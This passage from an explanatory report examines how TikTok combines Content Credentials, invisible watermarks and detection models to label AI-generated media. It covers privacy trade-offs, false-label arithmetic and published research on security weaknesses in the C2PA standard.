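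A provenance record need not name the creator. In its comments on the first draft of the code, WITNESS (2026) asked that marks contain no personally identifiable information by default and as little user data as possible. It compared provenance to a recipe that lists what AI and people each contributed, but added that "sometimes, it's about knowing the chef". That is harder to reconcile with anonymity unless creators can choose whether to be named. The final code goes some way towards separating personal information from the AI marks. It discourages privacy-sensitive metadata and suggests storing separately any that is necessary or that a user asks for.

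WITNESS's demands are therefore compatible if the compulsory record shows how AI changed a file but not who changed it. But leaving out the name may not be enough. WITNESS warns in its own surveillance report that times, locations and device identifiers from many files can together reveal a person, even if each detail is harmless alone. The code already requires a timestamp where the system has one, and every further detail about the editing tool makes the record more useful to viewers, but also to anyone trying to track down the person who used it. Lawmakers would have to decide which fields are compulsory and how precise each must be.

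The right to remain unverified also depends on how platforms treat files without credentials. Paquin expects that platforms could soon flag or prioritise media with a verified origin, and Dana Rao, then at Adobe, told ABC News that such content might become more trustworthy or valuable. If TikTok favoured signed videos, people with good reasons to avoid credentials would lose some of their audience. C2PA's harms assessment advises viewers not to dismiss content for lacking credentials, but platforms don't have to follow that advice when they rank posts.

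## Provenance and detection in TikTok's labelling system

Most files still have no Content Credentials, so TikTok cannot rely on them alone to find AI content. It combines them with creators' labels, invisible watermarks and detection models.

| Method | What it needs | Who can check it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's own label | An honest creator who knows the rule | Nobody, from the label alone | The creator forgets or lies |
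| Content Credentials | A tool that signs the file, and an intact manifest | Anyone with a C2PA-compatible program | The manifest disappears, or the signer leaves something out |
| Invisible watermark | A tool or platform that marks the file, and a matching decoder | Whoever has the decoder | Heavy editing or a deliberate attack destroys the mark |
| Detection model | The content, and training on similar AI output | Whoever runs the model | It misses some AI content and flags some real videos |

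A credential's signature should fail when someone alters the file, while an AI watermark should survive, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) explain in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. But both depend on the cooperation of a company that handled the file. Only a detection model can catch someone who generates a video with their own software, adds no mark and doesn't disclose that it is AI-generated.

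### The watermark only TikTok can read

TikTok announced its watermark in November 2025 because labels can disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again. TikTok said it would start adding the watermark to AI content made with its own tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to files uploaded with Content Credentials. It described the watermark as one "that only we can read".

An invisible watermark changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice. TikTok has not published its method, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark from Meta that hides a sequence of 256 ones and zeros in an image. The decoder extracts 256 digits from any image and counts how many match the sequence. An unmarked image should match about half of them by chance, and the researchers counted the watermark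 as present if at least three quarters matched. A compressed copy can therefore lose dozens of digits and still pass. If each digit from an unmarked image is effectively a coin toss, the chance of one passing is far below one in a trillion. A good watermark thus causes very few false labels, which is hard to achieve with a detection model.

The benefit for TikTok is clearest with a file from another company. Suppose TikTok reads OpenAI's manifest on a Sora clip and adds its own watermark. Somebody then downloads the clip, trims it in an app that removes the manifest, and posts it again. TikTok can still find its watermark and label the new copy.

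If someone uploads the same copy to YouTube instead, YouTube has no decoder to read the watermark. A journalist who finds the clip has no decoder either, although both could have checked the original manifest.

TikTok argues that secrecy makes the watermark harder for others to remove. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) partly support this in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report. They warn that attackers can use a public decoder to check whether an attempt to defeat the watermark has worked. But they also describe a compromise that TikTok could adopt, in which a company shares its decoder only with trusted parties such as journalists and other platforms.

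TikTok could also keep more of the file's history by having the watermark point to a stored copy of the manifest, as C2PA's guidance already allows. TikTok has not said what information its watermark contains. A file with credentials may be an ordinary photograph from a camera that signs its pictures, and if the watermark does not distinguish it from a Sora clip, TikTok could label a real picture as AI.

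### A public checker and a search for faces

The checking page TikTok launched in November 2026 gives the public some access to the watermark, although TikTok keeps the decoder. According to *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026), the page covers only content from TikTok's and ByteDance's own apps, so it would not identify the Sora clip as AI-generated, even if TikTok had watermarked the clip on arrival. A negative result does not mean that a video is real, but some users will probably read it that way.

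Google made SynthID Detector, a similar tool for its own watermark, generally available in October 2026, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026). Someone with a suspicious video may have to try one company's tool after another, and many companies don't have one. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six and fooled five of them.

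Content Credentials are more convenient here because one program can read them all. For example, according to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026), Google Messages on Android now uses them to show how someone made or edited a photo, video or audio file.

TikTok's public page may also help people who want to defeat the watermark, because they can now use it to test their attempts. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before a company opens a detector to the public, such as using several watermarks or unique keys. No public information shows whether TikTok has adopted either.

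TikTok launched a second tool, called likeness detection, at the same time. Politicians and accounts with many followers can use it to find and report AI content that uses their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). They must first verify their identity through a certified outside service and can then receive notifications, Kitson (2026) reports in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*. TikTok launched the tool globally ahead of a series of European elections in 2027, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026).

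This tool addresses a problem that credentials handle badly, because someone who makes a malicious deepfake of a politician has no reason to sign it. It also brings in the person depicted, who has information that no model has, such as whether she consented or ever made the speech in the video. But a politician could report genuine footage that embarrasses her, so TikTok still has to decide whether AI made it. Private individuals with few followers don't get the tool, though they can be victims of deepfakes too.

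No accuracy figures appear to be public for the watermark or for TikTok's detection models. The upload tests by journalists and researchers used only AI-generated files, so they measured how many of these TikTok failed to label, but not how often it mislabels real videos.

### How many labels would be wrong

Mislabelling even a small share of real videos can make many of the labels wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that TikTok receives 1,000,000 videos, of which 100,000 are synthetic. If its detector labels 90% of the synthetic videos and 2% of the real ones, it will apply 90,000 correct labels and 18,000 false ones, so one label in six will be wrong.

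The detector produces many false labels because real videos outnumber synthetic ones nine to one. If only 10,000 of the million videos were synthetic, the same detector would produce 9,000 correct labels and 19,800 false ones, so more than two thirds of its labels would be wrong.

If 30% of the 100,000 synthetic videos carry readable credentials, TikTok can label those 30,000 with few errors, but it misses the other 70,000 if it relies on credentials alone. It can also read credentials first and run the detector on the remaining files. The last row of the table assumes a stricter detector, which catches 70% of the synthetic videos and wrongly flags 0.2% of the real ones.

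| Approach | Correct AI labels | False labels | Synthetic videos missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials only | 30,000 | Few | 70,000 |
| Detector only | 90,000 | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| Credentials, then the same detector | 93,000 | About 18,000 | 7,000 |
| Credentials, then a stricter detector | 79,000 | About 1,800 | 21,000 |

Adding credentials to the original detector finds another 3,000 synthetic videos but barely changes the number of false labels, because the detector still examines all the real videos. With the stricter detector, only about one label in 45 is wrong, but TikTok misses three times as many synthetic videos. The better option depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and TikTok has not published the rates outsiders would need to judge its choice.

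A false label can reduce a creator's audience. In November 2025 TikTok said it would test a setting that lets people see less AI-generated content in their feeds, and this could also hide real videos that are falsely labelled. A label can also mislead without being false. Fortune (2024) pointed out that "AI-generated" may leave viewers unsure whether AI made the whole video or someone only edited it with AI. A manifest can record the difference, but this helps only the viewers who can see it.

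### Why missing credentials prove nothing

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "silent when absent". In the invented example, if no real video has credentials, 70,000 of the 970,000 files without them are synthetic. That is about 7%, compared with 10% of all uploads, so a file without credentials is slightly less likely to be synthetic than the average upload.

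Susser and colleagues argue that a platform could treat missing credentials as suspicious only if people attached them to everything, real or synthetic. Suppose that 90% of the real videos in the example also had credentials. Only 90,000 real videos would arrive without them, along with the 70,000 synthetic ones, so about 44% of the unsigned files would be synthetic. A missing credential would be a useful warning, but most files without one would still be real. Some would come from people with older phones, and others from people who left out credentials for the privacy reasons WITNESS describes.

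### Weaknesses in the standard itself

Even a credential that survives the upload may be less reliable than it looks. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue that the C2PA specifications fail to achieve their own security goals of letting checking programs detect changes to the credentials and to the protected parts of the file. The team, mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one member from the US National Security Agency, also carried out the first mathematical analysis of the standard's core protocols. They found that an attacker can replace the trusted timestamp on a signature without detection, which undermines the evidence of when the file was signed.

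The most worrying example concerns stolen or misused signing keys. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after someone showed that the camera could be made to sign an AI image. More than six months later, Adobe's checking program still reported the signature as valid and another program reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. C2PA does not require programs to check for revoked certificates.

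The researchers also changed the location recorded in a Google Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a certified checking program displayed the false location without a warning. The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected, partly so people can remove private details later. Other files became unverifiable. An unaltered image from an Arizona government pilot passed its checks in January 2025 but failed a year later because a certificate had expired.

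The two groups of researchers disagree about how much C2PA's product certification programme guarantees. In their Microsoft report, Young and colleagues call it a "foundation for high-confidence validation". Golaszewski and colleagues object that it relies largely on what companies report about themselves and does not examine their source code. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Andrew Jenks, the coalition's executive chair at the time of The Washington Post's test, co-wrote the Microsoft report. These ties are a reason for some caution about Young and colleagues' more favourable view, though they discuss the standard's limits frankly elsewhere in the report.

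C2PA does not appear to have published a reply to the study. Version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of the team's suggestions in January 2026, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns, according to Golaszewski and colleagues. C2PA publishes a general document on security threats and countermeasures, but it does not assess how likely or serious the threats are.

C2PA had a reasonable argument for at least one of its choices, which was to make revocation checks optional. A viewer's program may have to contact an outside server to run the check, and C2PA wanted to protect viewers' privacy. The researchers' reply seems stronger. They say a program could download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, though C2PA's specification forbids such lists.

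These weaknesses have a limited effect on how TikTok currently uses credentials. TikTok mainly looks for records that mark a file as AI-made, and few people want to forge those, except perhaps to discredit a real video. People have much more reason to forge a credential that identifies a picture as taken by a camera. California will require large platforms to display that information from January 2027, so TikTok will need to check for revoked certificates for its notices to be reliable.

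### The case for provenance

C2PA's supporters have a good answer to the complaint that credentials miss most AI content. They point out that people also dismiss real videos as fake, and a detector that finds no sign of AI cannot prove those people wrong. Young and colleagues write that only a signature on the original file gives trustworthy protection against such claims. Signatures also don't become less reliable as AI-generated video becomes more realistic.

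Sam Gregory of WITNESS began working on this problem about fifteen years ago, partly because people were claiming that real footage from Syria was fake. He welcomes Apple's decision to let the iPhone 18 Pro sign photo data at the moment of capture in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026). Ibrahim (2026) argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that such signatures let people check where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells this technology, but concedes that it is "not a silver bullet".

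Coverage should improve as more phones and editing programs write credentials, but the standard can be useful long before everyone adopts it. The 70,000 unsigned fakes in the example matter little to a news agency that wants to prove its own footage is genuine.

### The case for detection

Detectors matter a great deal to a platform that wants to warn its viewers, because anyone can run an open model that adds neither credentials nor a watermark. Young and colleagues, who generally favour provenance, still call detectors the main line of defence against malicious use of such models.

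They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf image detectors did much worse in research they cite, with a precision below 70% on difficult tests, so more than three in ten flags were wrong. TikTok can train its models on the videos it receives and may do better, but it has not published results showing this.

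Attackers can also learn to fool a detector. Microsoft's researchers reduced the success rate of one kind of attack from 41% to 2% by training the detector on examples of it. But new attacks and new generators will require more training, so this improvement may not last.

Young and colleagues also point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. A fake that passes a detector with a good reputation may be more convincing than one that nobody checked.

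### What combining them can achieve

TikTok combines the methods, and there is good evidence that this can work. Nemecek and colleagues studied files with a valid credential that mentions only human editing and a watermark that identifies them as AI-generated. Such files can exist because C2PA does not require signers to disclose that AI made a file. A program that checks only the credential finds no problem with these files.

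The researchers generated 500 images and prepared versions with different combinations of credentials and watermarks. They also compressed, cropped or otherwise degraded some copies. A program that compared the credentials and watermarks classified all 3,500 test images correctly. However, all the images came from one generator, and the researchers knew which watermark to look for. TikTok can read its own watermark but would need other companies' decoders to run the same check on their files.

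Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 gave high confidence in a file's history. All 20 required a valid manifest that matched the file's data, either attached to the file or retrieved from storage using a watermark.

This standard is difficult for a video platform to meet because re-encoding a video breaks its match with the manifest, even if a watermark leads back to a perfect copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore signing the re-encoded versions themselves.

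Combining methods also cannot prevent every misleading label. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can make a trivial change with an AI tool, which then accurately records that it edited the picture. If a platform shows only a short AI label, viewers may conclude that the whole scene is fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the picture changed and, if possible, a thumbnail of the original. They also want platforms to let people download or explore the full manifest.

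Susser and colleagues propose a different use for watermarks, measuring how much AI content a platform carries. They compare this to testing wastewater for a disease, which can show how far the disease has spread without identifying each patient. TikTok could use watermarks to estimate the share of synthetic videos among its uploads, which its label totals don't provide. It would need access to other companies' watermarks and some allowance for generators that don't add any to make a reliable estimate.
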